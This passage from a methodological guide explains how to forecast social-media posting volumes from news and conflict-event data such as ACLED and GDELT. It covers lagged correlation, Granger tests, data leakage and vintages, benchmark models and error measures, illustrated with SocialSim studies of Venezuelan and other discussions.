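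A source's reach can be local, regional, national or international, and ACLED has a field that describes the reach of the sources behind each record. A protest that international outlets covered is more likely to start a worldwide discussion than one that only a town newspaper covered. However, the field's value can change after the event when researchers add new sources to a record.

Choosing events by place takes as much care as choosing them by type. Ng and colleagues searched GDELT for events that mentioned Pakistan, but the largest named topic in the social-media dataset, with 1.4 million Twitter activities, was the disputed border between China and India. Their search would pick up a clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers only if its record also mentioned Pakistan.

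When the signal comes from another platform, the choice of community also matters. *Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram and Reddit During Political Turbulence* (2026) compared Reddit forums about Venezuela with the general news forum r/worldnews. Activity in the country forums was low and stable, while discussion of Venezuela in r/worldnews spiked briefly and sharply at major geopolitical events, mostly in long comment threads under a few submissions. A forecaster measuring international attention should therefore count comments in the general forum. The Venezuelan Reddit data in the 2021 experiments came from r/vzla, a country forum.

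### Choosing the date and the time zone

An event has at least three dates: the day it happened, the day the press reported it and the day it entered the database. The date of the event suits a study of what caused past discussion. The date of the report is usually closer to when distant readers learned of it. The date of entry matters for a forecast because the forecaster could not have used the record before then.

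Event dates in ACLED are sometimes estimates. When a report says only that something happened "last week", ACLED enters the Wednesday or Thursday of that week and gives the record a time-precision code of 2. When the report gives only the month, ACLED usually enters the midpoint of the month, with code 3. When a source gives one death toll for several days, ACLED divides it evenly, so 12 deaths over three days become 4 a day. Assigning events to midweek and mid-month dates creates small artificial bumps in daily data, so daily models should exclude records with codes 2 and 3 or use weekly totals.

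Since 1 April 2013, GDELT 1.0 has stored each event under the day its software found the event in the news. Files for earlier periods store events under the day they happened, so a model trained on both periods receives two different kinds of signal in the same column.

An event's date also depends on the time zone. Many databases use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is four hours ahead of Caracas, so a protest there at 9 p.m. on 23 January falls at 1 a.m. on 24 January in UTC. According to the GDELT Project's *GDELT 2.0 Television API Now Supports Timezone Adjustment*, the project's television data were once entirely in UTC, which made it difficult to match coverage with local events. The API now lets users adjust the time zone, but it applies one fixed offset to the whole period of a query, so results for countries that change their clocks in summer will be an hour off for part of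 the year.

The safest approach is to store every post and article with its full UTC time and group them into days later. ACLED's events have no hour, so their dates can't be converted to UTC, and it is better to count posts by the local day of the country where the events happen.

### Finding the lag

Posts may respond to an event within minutes or a day later. **Lagged correlation** measures this delay by sliding one series along the other and recording how well they match at each step. With x for the event signal, y for the posts and k for the delay, the correlation is

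r(k) = Σ (xₜ₋ₖ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ (xₜ₋ₖ − x̄)² × Σ (yₜ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result lies between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means that the two series are high and low together once the events have moved k steps later. If r(k) is highest at k = 3 in hourly data, posts tend to follow events by about three hours. If it is highest at k = −3, posts come first.

Iamnitchi and colleagues applied this to hourly counts from GDELT and Twitter during the Venezuelan crisis. They split the data into 168-hour weeks, numbered from 1 January 2019, and calculated each week's correlation at many hourly shifts, separately for pro-Maduro and anti-Maduro tweets in Spanish and in English. Twitter activity was highly correlated with earlier GDELT events only in particular weeks, and the four groups reacted differently. In their chart, a negative shift means that Twitter follows GDELT, the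 reverse of the convention above. Software packages also differ in their sign conventions, so testing the code on two invented series whose order is known is useful.

Other results from the same crisis are also evidence against using a single lag for all posts. *Drivers of Polarized Discussions on Twitter during Venezuela Political Crisis* (2021) found that opposed communities responded to different outside sources depending on the language they tweeted in. Ng and colleagues cite evidence that tweets about Guaidó's declaration followed outside events and news, while tweets about the late president Hugo Chávez were strongly correlated with Reddit activity.

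A strong correlation over a single week can be weak evidence, because one large burst in both series can produce most of it. For two unrelated series of 168 independent values, the number of hours in a week, about one correlation in 20 falls outside ±0.15. Testing every hourly shift from 24 hours back to 24 hours ahead involves 49 comparisons, so an analyst should expect two or three such results by chance. Hourly counts are also far from independent, since both posting and news publishing drop at night. Subtracting the usual value for each hour of the day removes most of this shared rhythm.

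Trends can hide a link between events and social-media activity. *Cross-Platform Digital Discourse Analysis of Iran* (2026) compared daily protest counts with daily keyword matches on Twitter and found a same-day correlation of −0.19. The rank correlation, which gives less weight to extreme days, was −0.21. Protests generally increased over the period, while keyword matches came in occasional spikes. Correlating the day-to-day changes would show whether the spikes tended to follow jumps in protests. The reported correlations give little reason to expect that a raw count of Iranian protests would improve a forecast of those tweets.

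Whatever method the forecaster uses, they must choose the lag using only training data. Choosing the lag that best fits the test weeks gives the model information about the values it is supposed to predict.

### When the news follows the platform

Many newsrooms use social media as a source. The Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA) reports that journalists in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East use Twitter to gather news, and its original research covered newsrooms in Mexico and Venezuela. Suppose a video starts spreading on Twitter on Monday morning, newspapers write about it that afternoon, and the discussion continues until Wednesday. In daily data, Monday's articles precede and correlate with Tuesday's posts, even though the posts would have continued without the articles.

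When articles report a reaction on social media, hourly data can show this, because the number of posts will rise before the number of articles does. Reading the early articles also helps, since they often embed or quote the posts. The forecaster can then count these articles separately from those that report an event.

A series that moves first does not necessarily cause the one that follows. The GDELT Project's *Temporal Relationship Between Daily Reports Of COVID-19 Infections* summarises a study of news articles, tweets and reported cases between February 2020 and April 2021. In ten countries, including Brazil, India and Italy, both articles and tweets about COVID-19 preceded the reported infections. In Poland and the Philippines, tweets came first, then reported infections, then GDELT articles. News from abroad and delays in testing could both explain why people discussed the disease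 before the local figures rose.

### The Granger test

A more demanding test asks whether past events help predict posts once the past posts are already in the model. The test takes its name from the economist Clive Granger. It compares two regressions:

yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + … + bₚyₜ₋ₚ + error

yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + … + bₚyₜ₋ₚ + c₁xₜ₋₁ + … + c_q xₜ₋q + error

The shorter regression uses p past days of posts. The longer one adds q past days of events. If S₁ and S₂ are their sums of squared errors and n is the number of days, the test statistic is

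F = [(S₁ − S₂)/q] / [S₂/(n − p − q − 1)]

Suppose a model predicts posts from the previous three days of posts, using 60 usable days, and adding the previous three days of events reduces the sum of squared errors from 100 to 85. Then F = (15/3)/(85/53), or about 3.1. If past events did not help predict posts, F would exceed about 2.8 only one time in 20, so a researcher would usually report that events "Granger-cause" posts.

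The test handles the video example reasonably well, because Monday's posts already predict Tuesday's and the articles add little to that prediction. Running the test in reverse, with posts predicting events, shows whether news also follows activity on the platform, and the same data can pass in both directions.

Passing a Granger causality test does not establish a cause, since a third factor may drive both series. If organisers announce a march in advance, journalists may write about it on Monday and supporters may post about it on Tuesday, and the articles will pass the test even if no supporter read them. The test can also miss a real effect. If a reaction starts and ends on the day of the event, yesterday's events can't predict it in daily data. The standard version assumes a steady, linear relationship, which conflicts with the Venezuelan finding that the link was strong only in some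 weeks. Trending series can also pass by chance. Finally, the test measures fit on the same data used to estimate the regression, so a signal can pass it and still make real forecasts worse.

### Leakage and vintages

**Leakage** is the use of information that nobody had on the day of the forecast. It makes a model look better in tests than it will be in live use. Some leakage is obvious, such as giving the model tomorrow's posts, but most comes from data corrected or completed after the forecast date. A conditional forecast is not leakage as long as it is labeled as conditional.

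ACLED (2023) sets no limit on how far back it revises events within its coverage of a country, and it codes a new source's older reports before beginning regular coverage of that source. A protest from last year may therefore enter the database this year. Battles and violence against civilians were the least likely to appear early in the records that Razakason and colleagues followed, so a test on the finished database will overstate the accuracy of a model that relies on battles more than that of a model that relies on protests.

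Dated copies of the database, called vintages, keep later additions and edits out of a forecast. For a forecast dated 1 March, the model uses only the copy that existed on 1 March, for both training and inputs. The copies have to come from regular downloads because a finished ACLED file does not show when each event first appeared. Razakason and colleagues point out that an event's timestamp changes whenever someone edits any part of its record.

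ACLED's guide to maintaining a local copy advises users to remove deleted events, replace changed ones and add those that arrive late. This keeps the copy accurate but erases the earlier version, so a forecaster should save a dated file before each update. GDELT's daily files are easier to use for this purpose because those from April 2013 onwards group events by the day the software found them.

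An invented example shows what happens without vintages. A protest begins in Caracas at 10 p.m. on Thursday, which is 2 a.m. on Friday in UTC. The forecaster counts posts by UTC day and forecasts each day's count at midnight UTC, just before the day begins. ACLED dates the protest to Thursday and publishes the record the following Monday. The model forecasts the previous day's count, plus 8,000 if the database shows a protest on the previous day.

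| Day | Posts | Protests on this day, finished database | Protests published so far | Forecast with finished database | Forecast with vintages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wednesday | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Thursday | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Friday | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Saturday | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Sunday | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
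| Monday | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

With the finished database, the model predicts Friday's spike exactly, even though it made that forecast at 8 p.m. in Caracas, two hours before the protest began. Its average error over the week is about 1,140 posts a day. With vintages, the average error is about 2,290, the same as for a forecast that repeats the previous day's count, so the event signal added nothing a live forecaster could have used.

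Late entry and the day boundary both contributed to the error in the test. Even if ACLED had published the record immediately, the protest would still have happened after the forecast. The signal could be useful if the forecaster counted posts by the Caracas day, made the forecast at midnight there and took events from news articles. Some reports of the protest would then already exist, and most of the posts would still be to come.

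Forecasters without saved past versions of the event data can approximate them by delaying the event signal by the source's usual publication lag, which is up to nine days for weekly ACLED data on Venezuela. The delay catches the worst cases of leakage, though it does not undo later corrections or remove events added months late. If most of a model's advantage disappears after the delay, the advantage probably came from leakage or from events too recent for the source to have published in time.

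## Setting a history-only benchmark and a measure of error

In the Caracas example, only a comparison with a forecast that repeated the previous day's count showed that the event signal added nothing. Any test of an event signal needs a similar benchmark, a simple forecast based only on past activity. It also needs an error measure that suits the forecast's purpose, because the choice of measure often determines which forecast scores best.

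### Four benchmarks

Ng and colleagues compared four benchmarks on the SocialSim data. The simplest is the **shifted baseline**. If T is the last hour with data and S is the length of the forecast, then

ŷ(T + h) = y(T + h − S), for h = 1, …, S

where y is the actual count and ŷ the forecast. In a one-week forecast, the figure for Monday at 9 a.m. is the count from the previous Monday at 9 a.m. The method needs no fitting and preserves the daily and weekly rhythm of posting. It also replays last week's spikes on the same weekdays, whether or not anything happens. *t₀* (2026), a report on a recent forecasting model, calls this kind of forecast seasonal naive when the shift matches a natural cycle. The plain naive forecast repeats the last value across the whole horizon, a poor choice for hourly counts if the last value comes from the middle of the night.

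**ARIMA** (autoregressive integrated moving average) is the standard statistical method. It predicts each count from earlier counts and from its own earlier mistakes:

Xₜ = μ + φ₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + φₚXₜ₋ₚ − θ₁εₜ₋₁ − … − θ_q εₜ₋q

The φ weights apply to the last p counts, the θ weights apply to the last q forecast errors, and μ is a constant. A third setting, d, is the number of times the forecaster replaces the series with its hour-to-hour changes before fitting, which removes trends. Ng and colleagues tried 24, 48, 72 and 96 hours for both p and q, and 0, 1 and 2 for d. They kept the one of the 48 combinations with the lowest error on a separate validation week. This took about 12 hours per topic, compared with two minutes for the Hawkes process.

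An ARIMA forecast tends to settle as it reaches further ahead, because it must use its own predictions as inputs and assume that future errors are zero. In the simplest version, with one past count, μ = 50 and φ₁ = 0.5, a last count of 500 gives forecasts of 300, 200, 150 and 125, which continue towards 100. With more past hours, the model can also reproduce a daily cycle, but it cannot produce a new burst.

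The **Hawkes process**, the type of model that Crane and Sornette fitted to YouTube views, works with the time of each post. Ng and colleagues used the form

λ(t) = μ + Σ αβ e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Each earlier post, made at time tᵢ, immediately raises the posting rate λ(t) by αβ, and this increase then decays. α is the average number of further posts that one post directly prompts. Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017) call it the branching factor in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*. Suppose posts arrive from outside at a rate μ of 10 an hour, α is 0.8 and β is 0.5 per hour. Each outside post leads on average to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 posts, counting itself, so activity averages 50 posts an hour. The increase from each post halves about every 1.4 hours.

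The constant μ replaces Crane and Sornette's V(t), the activity with outside causes. Because μ is fixed, the benchmark assumes that outside influence arrives at a steady rate. Its forecasts contain bursts, but at random times.

The fourth benchmark averages the ARIMA and Hawkes forecasts for each hour. Ng and colleagues tried it because ARIMA matched the level of activity more closely, while the Hawkes process better matched its fluctuations.

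### Measures of error

The **absolute percentage error** of the total (APE) compares the total forecast, Ŷ, with the actual total, Y:

APE = 100 × |Y − Ŷ| / Y

Percentage error on the total measures whether a forecast gets the volume right, but not the timing. It also treats high and low forecasts unequally. If the true total is 100, a forecast of 200 has an error of 100 per cent, while a forecast of 50 has an error of 50 per cent. The error of a low forecast cannot exceed 100 per cent, but the error of a high forecast has no limit. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) gives the same warning about the hourly version, and adds that it becomes unstable when the true values are close to zero.

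**Symmetric percentage error** reduces this imbalance, but two versions have almost the same name. Mubang and Hall (2022), in *Simulating User-Level Twitter Activity with XGBoost and Probabilistic Hybrid Models*, apply it to the totals:

S-APE = 100 × |Y − Ŷ| / (Y + Ŷ)

Forecasts of 200 and 50 now both score 33 per cent. Ng and colleagues instead calculate an error for each hour and average the results, so timing matters:

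sMAPE = (1/n) Σ 200 × |yₜ − ŷₜ| / (|yₜ| + |ŷₜ|)

This version runs from 0 to 200. An hour without posts scores 200 if the forecast is above zero, whether it is 1 or 1,000. One of the YouTube topics, African debt to China, had 205 videos and comments in 66 days, so at least 87 per cent of its hours were empty. For such a series, the score depends mostly on how often the forecast is exactly zero.

**Root mean squared error** (RMSE) rewards the right number at the right time:

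RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)²]

Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each error before averaging, so one miss of 90 posts counts as much as 81 misses of 10. RMSE is in posts per hour or day, so busy topics have larger errors than quiet ones even when the forecasts are equally good.

Mubang and Hall also calculate **RMSE on normalised cumulative counts**. They turn both series into running totals, divide each by its own final value so that it ends at 1, and take the RMSE between the two curves. This measures how well the forecast matches the pace of activity over the period but not its level, so a forecast ten times too high in every hour has an error of zero.

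**Volatility error** is the difference between the standard deviations of the two series:

VE = |σ(y) − σ(ŷ)|

A forecast does well if it varies as much as the real series, even if the variation occurs at different times. Skewness error similarly compares the lopsidedness of the two series, which is high when a series has many quiet hours and a few very busy ones. **Dynamic time warping** stretches the two series in time to line them up, keeping the values in order, and adds up the remaining differences.

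### Why a late spike scores worse than no spike

Suppose a topic draws 10, 10, 10, 100, 10, 10 and 10 posts over a week. One forecaster predicts a spike of the right size, but a day late (10, 10, 10, 10, 100, 10, 10). Another predicts 10 every day. A third predicts the week's average, about 22.9, every day.

| Measure (0 is perfect) | Right spike, one day late | Flat at 10 | Flat at 22.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
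| RMSE | 48.1 | 34.0 | 31.5 |
| APE of the total | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| S-APE of the total | 0% | 39% | 0% |
| sMAPE, averaged over days | 47 | 23 | 85 |
| RMSE on normalised cumulative counts | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Volatility error | 0 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0 | 90 | 154 |

The late forecast is 90 posts too low on the fourth day and 90 too high on the fifth, so its RMSE is √[(90² + 90²)/7] = 48.1. The flat forecast at 10 makes only the first error, so its RMSE is √(90²/7) = 34.0. It scores better, although it misses 56 per cent of the week's posts and gives no warning of the spike. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty, according to *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025). *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) describes the same problem in forecasts of household electricity use, where a peak predicted half an hour early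 can score worse than a flat line.

Under RMSE, a forecaster who is less than half sure of the day scores better on average by leaving the full spike out. A spike forecast three days late has the same RMSE as one forecast a day late, 48.1. The cumulative measure is 0.21 for one day late and 0.37 for three, but a flat line still scores better in this example.

A little algebra shows that the preference is general. Rescale the true series so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation 1. Let the forecast also average 0, with standard deviation s and correlation r with the truth. The mean squared error is then

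1 + s² − 2rs

which is lowest when s = r. If the forecast's correlation with the truth is 0.5, the best score goes to a forecast that varies half as much as the real series. Training a model to minimise squared error therefore teaches it to flatten whatever it cannot predict well, and some volatility error is unavoidable unless the correlation is perfect.

This happened with real data in the SocialSim work, where Iamnitchi and colleagues forecast Venezuelan tweets linking Maduro to drug trafficking. They used a simple autoregressive model and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The autoregressive model had the lower RMSE, even though it predicted a nearly flat line and XGBoost captured a spike about 18 hours into the forecast.

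Adding a measure of the total does not solve the problem, because the flat line at 22.9 has the lowest RMSE of the three and a perfect total. The flat line scores badly on volatility error, but a spike gets a perfect score on that measure whichever day of the week it falls on. A forecast meant to warn of spikes needs a measure that checks for them directly and allows for small errors in timing.

### Scoring spikes within a tolerance

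Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PeakFocus*, score forecasts of peaks in electricity demand by matching predicted peaks with real ones. Adapted to daily posts, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold for a spike using the training data, such as three times the median day.
2. Merge neighbouring days above the threshold into one spike, dated to its highest day.
3. Pair each forecast spike with a real one if they are within the tolerance, taking the closest pairs first and using each spike only once.
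4. Calculate precision (the share of forecast spikes that have a match), recall (the share of real spikes that have a match) and F1, as for the topic classifier.

With a threshold of 30 and a tolerance of one day, the late forecast in the example has a precision and recall of 100 per cent. Both flat forecasts have a recall of zero. For matched spikes, the forecaster can report errors in size and timing separately. *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* (2026), a study of floods, subtracts the observed peak time from the forecast peak time, so a positive number means the forecast was late.

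Counting each spike only once prevents inflated scores. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) defines a looser recall, which counts every real event that has any prediction within the tolerance. If real spikes occur on days 4 and 6, a single forecast spike on day 5 gives a recall of 100 per cent under this definition, but 50 per cent under one-to-one matching.

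A wide tolerance can also make a weak forecast look strong. *Operational early warning of thunderstorm-driven power outages from open data* (2025) tested a model on four real peaks in outages. Its F1 was 22 per cent with a tolerance of 24 hours, 44 per cent with 36 hours and 67 per cent with 48 hours. A simpler model scored 57 per cent at 48 hours, and the two models' recall differed by only one peak. Forecasters should therefore state the number of spikes, give results for several tolerances chosen before they see the test data, and score the shifted baseline in the same way. In a one-week forecast with a tolerance of three days, a spike placed on the fourth day matches a spike on any day, so even a replay of last week can score well by luck.

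### Which benchmark won

Ng and colleagues forecast 15 topics, five from each of the three SocialSim datasets. The Venezuelan topics were arrests, the military, international aid, Hugo Chávez and descriptions of Maduro as a dictator. Each topic had one Twitter series and one YouTube series, for a total of 30. The researchers trained on 52 days of data, tuned ARIMA on the next week, and forecast all 168 hours of the week after that without using any platform data from that week.

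They combined the topics in each dataset and platform, giving six groups of results. The table below counts the groups in which each method had the lowest error.

| Measure | ARIMA | Hawkes | Shifted baseline | Average of ARIMA and Hawkes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE of the total | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| RMSE | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| sMAPE, averaged over hours | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Dynamic time warping | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
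| Skewness error | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Volatility error | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

ARIMA did best on RMSE, but never by predicting realistic bursts. Ng and colleagues found that its forecasts were often smooth or implausibly regular, and for tweets about Pakistan's former prime minister Nawaz Sharif, the forecasts missed the size of the swings by a factor of about ten. The shifted baseline never had the lowest RMSE, as the double penalty would suggest, because it replays old spikes at times when new ones rarely occur. Replaying spikes is also why it did best on volatility most often.

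A forecast can get the total nearly right and still be poor hour by hour. On Twitter discussion of the China-Pakistan corridor, the shifted baseline's total was wrong by only 0.64 per cent, but its RMSE was 37 per cent higher than the Hawkes process's. Some of the total's accuracy may be luck, because overestimates and underestimates cancel when topics and hours are added up. ARIMA's error on the same total was 271 per cent, so it forecast about 3.7 times the real activity.

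Whether averaging two forecasts helps also depends on whether their errors cancel. On Venezuelan Twitter, the total error was 36 per cent for ARIMA and 75 per cent for the Hawkes process. Their average had an error of 55 per cent, about halfway, because both forecasts erred in the same direction. On YouTube discussion of China's projects in East Africa, the forecasts erred in opposite directions, and averaging them reduced errors of 54 and 79 per cent to 11 per cent.

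To rank the methods overall, Ng and colleagues divided each method's error on each of six measures by the sum of all four methods' errors on that measure, then averaged the six results. Lower scores are better, and a typical method scores 0.25.

| Dataset | ARIMA | Hawkes | Shifted baseline | Average of ARIMA and Hawkes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, Twitter | 0.244 | 0.231 | 0.285 | 0.240 |
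| Venezuela, YouTube | 0.227 | 0.281 | 0.235 | 0.256 |
| China-Pakistan corridor, Twitter | 0.364 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.266 |
| China-Pakistan corridor, YouTube | 0.309 | 0.249 | 0.208 | 0.234 |
| East Africa, Twitter | 0.354 | 0.218 | 0.225 | 0.203 |
| East Africa, YouTube | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.190 | 0.200 |
| All | 0.311 | 0.237 | 0.219 | 0.233 |

The shifted baseline has the best overall score but came last on Venezuelan Twitter. Ng and colleagues attribute its poor results on Venezuela to the strong link between posts there and outside events such as protests and power cuts. If a model with event signals beats only the shifted baseline on Venezuelan Twitter, it has beaten the weakest of the four. The ranking also depends on which measures go into the score. Without skewness and volatility, ARIMA would lead on Venezuelan Twitter with 0.203, and the Hawkes process would fall from first to third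 with 0.278.

The forecast horizon also affects how the methods compare. In a separate test, Ng and colleagues forecast one day at a time and gave the methods the real counts up to the start of each day. The shifted baseline beat ARIMA in 66 of 90 comparisons on Twitter and 68 of 90 on YouTube. Most of these wins were on the measures of total, dynamic time warping, skewness and volatility, but ARIMA still had the lower RMSE on 24 of the 30 series. With a one-week horizon, the shifted baseline won only slightly more than half of the comparisons on Twitter and 59 per cent on YouTube. A benchmark should therefore have the same horizon as the event-based model and receive new platform data equally often.

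Mubang and Hall found a similar pattern in 24-hour forecasts of ten topics on the China-Pakistan corridor. The shifted baseline had the highest RMSE of their five benchmarks, 85.6 compared with 71.0 to 79.3 for the others. But it came second on a combined score, almost level with ARMA (ARIMA without differencing) and ahead of ARIMA.

### Fixed frequencies on GitHub

In the SocialSim test on GitHub, teams had to make much more detailed predictions about which user would do what, to which project (or repository), and when. Blythe and colleagues compared methods including a shifted baseline that replayed the previous two weeks. The method that generally did best used each user's own past to set a fixed rate of activity and fixed odds for each kind of action. If someone had acted 40 times in a month, 30 of them on one project, the simulation would keep that person at 40 actions a month and have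 them choose that project three times in four.

No method was best on every measure. The replay did comparatively well at predicting which projects would be popular, but much worse than the fixed frequencies at predicting how many reported problems and requests each project would receive. Most of the methods worked better with one month of training data than with more, because behaviour kept changing.

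The approach suits GitHub better than Twitter because it can't predict the activity of users with no history. New users accounted for almost 20 per cent of recent GitHub actions. In the East African Twitter data, at least 60 per cent of the users active during the test period had not appeared in the training data, according to Iamnitchi and colleagues. Adding up fixed rates for all users also gives a roughly constant total, so the method, like a flat line, misses rises and falls in volume.

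### Stronger history-only models

Since these experiments, developers have released forecasting models that are pretrained on large collections of series and can forecast a new series without fitting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three such models each had lower errors than every statistical or neural benchmark listed on GIFT-Eval, a public test of forecasting models. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared some of them with ARIMA on several datasets. On the EdgeTraffic dataset, the best pretrained models had a symmetric percentage error of 17 per cent over 10 steps, against 22 per cent for ARIMA. Over 1,800 steps, the pretrained model Chronos-2 had an error of 28 per cent, against more than 65 per cent for ARIMA.

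These results do not show how the models handle political crises on Twitter. Even so, beating ARIMA does not show that an event-based model's events are useful if a pretrained model does better. Forecasters who test a pretrained model on old data should check whether its training data include the test period, which would be another form of leakage.

The other essential benchmark is the event-based model without its event signals. Mubang and Hall's best model used Twitter and Reddit data and improved on ARMA's combined score by 16.9 per cent. The same model with Twitter data alone improved on it by 14.9 per cent and had a slightly lower RMSE than the version with Reddit. Most of the gain over ARMA therefore came from using history better, and comparing only the Reddit version with ARMA would not have shown this.

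## Building a model that takes both history and events

After setting a history-only benchmark, the forecaster can build a model that also uses event signals. These models range from simple regressions to neural networks trained on millions of news articles. They differ mainly in how much data they need and in what they assume about how the reaction to an event builds and fades.

### Regression on past counts and past events

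The simplest design is the longer regression from the Granger test, with one past day of posts and one of events:

yₜ = a + b yₜ₋₁ + c xₜ₋₁

Suppose x counts news articles. Three invented days are enough to find a, b and c by hand.

| Day being predicted | Posts the day before | Articles the day before | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| One day after heavy coverage | 1,000 | 1,100 | 3,000 |
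| Two days after heavy coverage | 3,000 | 100 | 2,200 |

One day after heavy coverage, 1,000 extra articles go with 2,000 extra posts, so c = 2. Two days after, the article count is back to normal, but the previous day's 2,000 extra posts are followed by 1,200 extra posts, so b = 0.6. The quiet day then gives a = 1,000 − 600 − 200 = 200. With more days of data, no set of values fits exactly, and the usual method is to choose the values with the smallest sum of squared errors.

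Suppose there are 1,000 posts today and the press publishes 600 articles, 500 more than usual. The forecast for tomorrow is 200 + 0.6 × 1,000 + 2 × 600 = 2,000 posts. Each extra article adds 2 posts the next day, 1.2 the day after, 0.72 the day after that, and so on, for a total of 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. The 500 extra articles therefore add 2,500 posts.

The estimate of c is based on a single day of heavy coverage. If half of that day's extra posts were about a football match, c should be 1.

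Forecasting two days ahead with this equation requires tomorrow's article count. The forecaster can avoid this by fitting a separate regression for each horizon h that predicts yₜ₊ₕ directly from what is known today. This also stops forecast errors from carrying over from one day to the next, although the event coefficient usually shrinks as the horizon grows.

Many forecasters fit the model to ln(1 + y) and ln(1 + x), adding 1 because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Events then multiply posts instead of adding to them. With c = 0.5, four times as many articles roughly double the next day's posts. If a day is equally likely to bring 100 or 10,000 posts, the average of the logarithms corresponds to about 1,000 posts, but the true average is 5,050. A model fitted to logarithms therefore tends to forecast totals that are too low unless the forecaster corrects for this when converting back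 to posts.

*Triggered* (2026) applies this kind of regression, a vector autoregression, to posting by extremist groups. Each series has its own equation, which contains the past values of every series. In the analysis of news coverage, the equations also include the logarithm of GDELT's total daily news volume and a separate adjustment for each day of the week. These additions account for busy news days and weekly habits, which could otherwise look like a reaction to a particular story. The news volume comes from the same day as the posts, which works for explaining past behaviour, but a live forecast would have to use the previous day's figure.

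A regression with too many inputs has no single best fit. Using three past days of each of the 33 outside series for Venezuela would require 99 event coefficients, and infinitely many combinations of their values would fit the 53 training days perfectly. Besides merging series, the forecaster can add to the sum of squared errors a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients, which pulls weakly supported ones towards zero.

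### A Hawkes process with an outside input

The Hawkes benchmark assumed that outside influence arrives at a constant rate. Rizoiu, Xie and colleagues (2016), in *Expecting to be HIP*, replaced the constant with a measured series. They modelled daily views of YouTube videos, with sharing of each video on other sites as the outside input:

ξ[t] = μ s[t] + C Σ ξ[t − τ] (τ + c)^−(1+θ), for τ = 1, …, t

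ξ[t] is the expected number of views on day t and s[t] the number of shares or tweets. μ is the number of views that one share brings directly. As in Crane and Sornette's model, the sum adds views that earlier views prompted, and their influence fades as a power of the delay τ. C sets the strength of this spreading, θ sets how quickly people lose interest, and c keeps the influence finite at very short delays.

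Suppose μ = 100, C = 0.5, c = 1 and θ = 1, and a video receives 10 shares on day 0 and none afterwards. The model gives 1,000 views on day 0, then 125, 71 and 47 on the next three days. The total eventually reaches about 1,480, of which 1,000 come directly from the shares and 480 from spreading. If the video had received 20 shares, all these view counts would double. This proportionality makes the model easy to use, but it cannot represent an audience that ignores further articles about news it has already heard.

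Fitting a full Hawkes process requires the time of each view, and the computing time grows with the square of the number of views. Rizoiu and colleagues avoided both problems by working out the average over all possible sequences of views, which requires only daily totals. They also added an initial shock and a constant background to represent promotion missing from the data. The resulting model has six values to estimate for each video.

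The test covered 13,738 videos from 2014. The model learned from each video's first 90 days and forecast its total views for days 91 to 120. The forecasts were conditional because the model used the actual number of shares in those 30 days. The researchers converted each total into a rank among all the videos and measured how far the forecast rank was from the true one. The average error was 4.96 percentile points, compared with 6.94 for a linear regression given the same share counts. For 4,006 videos with a very large jump in shares during the forecast period, the error was 5.11 for the model and 9.24 for the regression.

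The medians were closer, at 3 and 3.75 points, which means much of the advantage came from videos that regression forecast badly. The test also favoured event inputs in two ways. It included only videos with at least 100 shares and 100 tweets by day 120, a condition nobody could have checked on day 90. People also usually watch a video before sharing it, so share counts partly reflect the views the model is trying to predict. Granger tests gave no consistent result in either direction. News articles about a protest would be a cleaner input, because they depend less on the platform's activity.

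A forecaster should check the fitted values before extending the horizon, because they show when a forecast is unsafe. One video about a brain disorder had 36 shares and 15,687 views in its first 90 days, then 229 shares and 2.42 million views in the next 30. The fitted model had indicated the video's potential, but its estimate of the total response to one unit of outside attention was about 7 × 10⁷². An estimate that high means each view prompts more than one further view on average, so the forecast grows without limit.

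To apply the design to posts about Venezuela, the forecaster would replace shares with daily article counts. The model can fail when the training period contains almost no outside activity, because there is then little data for estimating μ.

### A 24-hour push on a network of followers

Huynh and colleagues, in their study of reactions to DeepSeek R1, tracked individual Bluesky users instead of totals. Their model resembles those used for epidemics. Each user i has a probability Sᵢ of not yet having joined the discussion, Iᵢ of being active in it and Rᵢ of having left it. These change over time as

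dSᵢ/dt = −β Sᵢ eᵢ(t) − μ(t) Sᵢ

dIᵢ/dt = β Sᵢ eᵢ(t) + μ(t) Sᵢ − γ Iᵢ

dRᵢ/dt = γ Iᵢ

where eᵢ(t) is the expected number of active users that user i follows. β measures how strongly each of them draws the user in, and γ is the rate at which active users leave. μ(t) is the outside push. It has one value during the 24 hours of 27 January 2025 and a lower, constant value at all other times.

The researchers estimated the push from users who followed nobody already active. If 1,000 such users are silent at the start of an hour and 5 of them post about DeepSeek during it, the push is 0.005 per hour. They fixed this value before fitting the model to the activity curve, so β was the only quantity left to fit. Otherwise, different combinations of the push and β could have explained the same rise.

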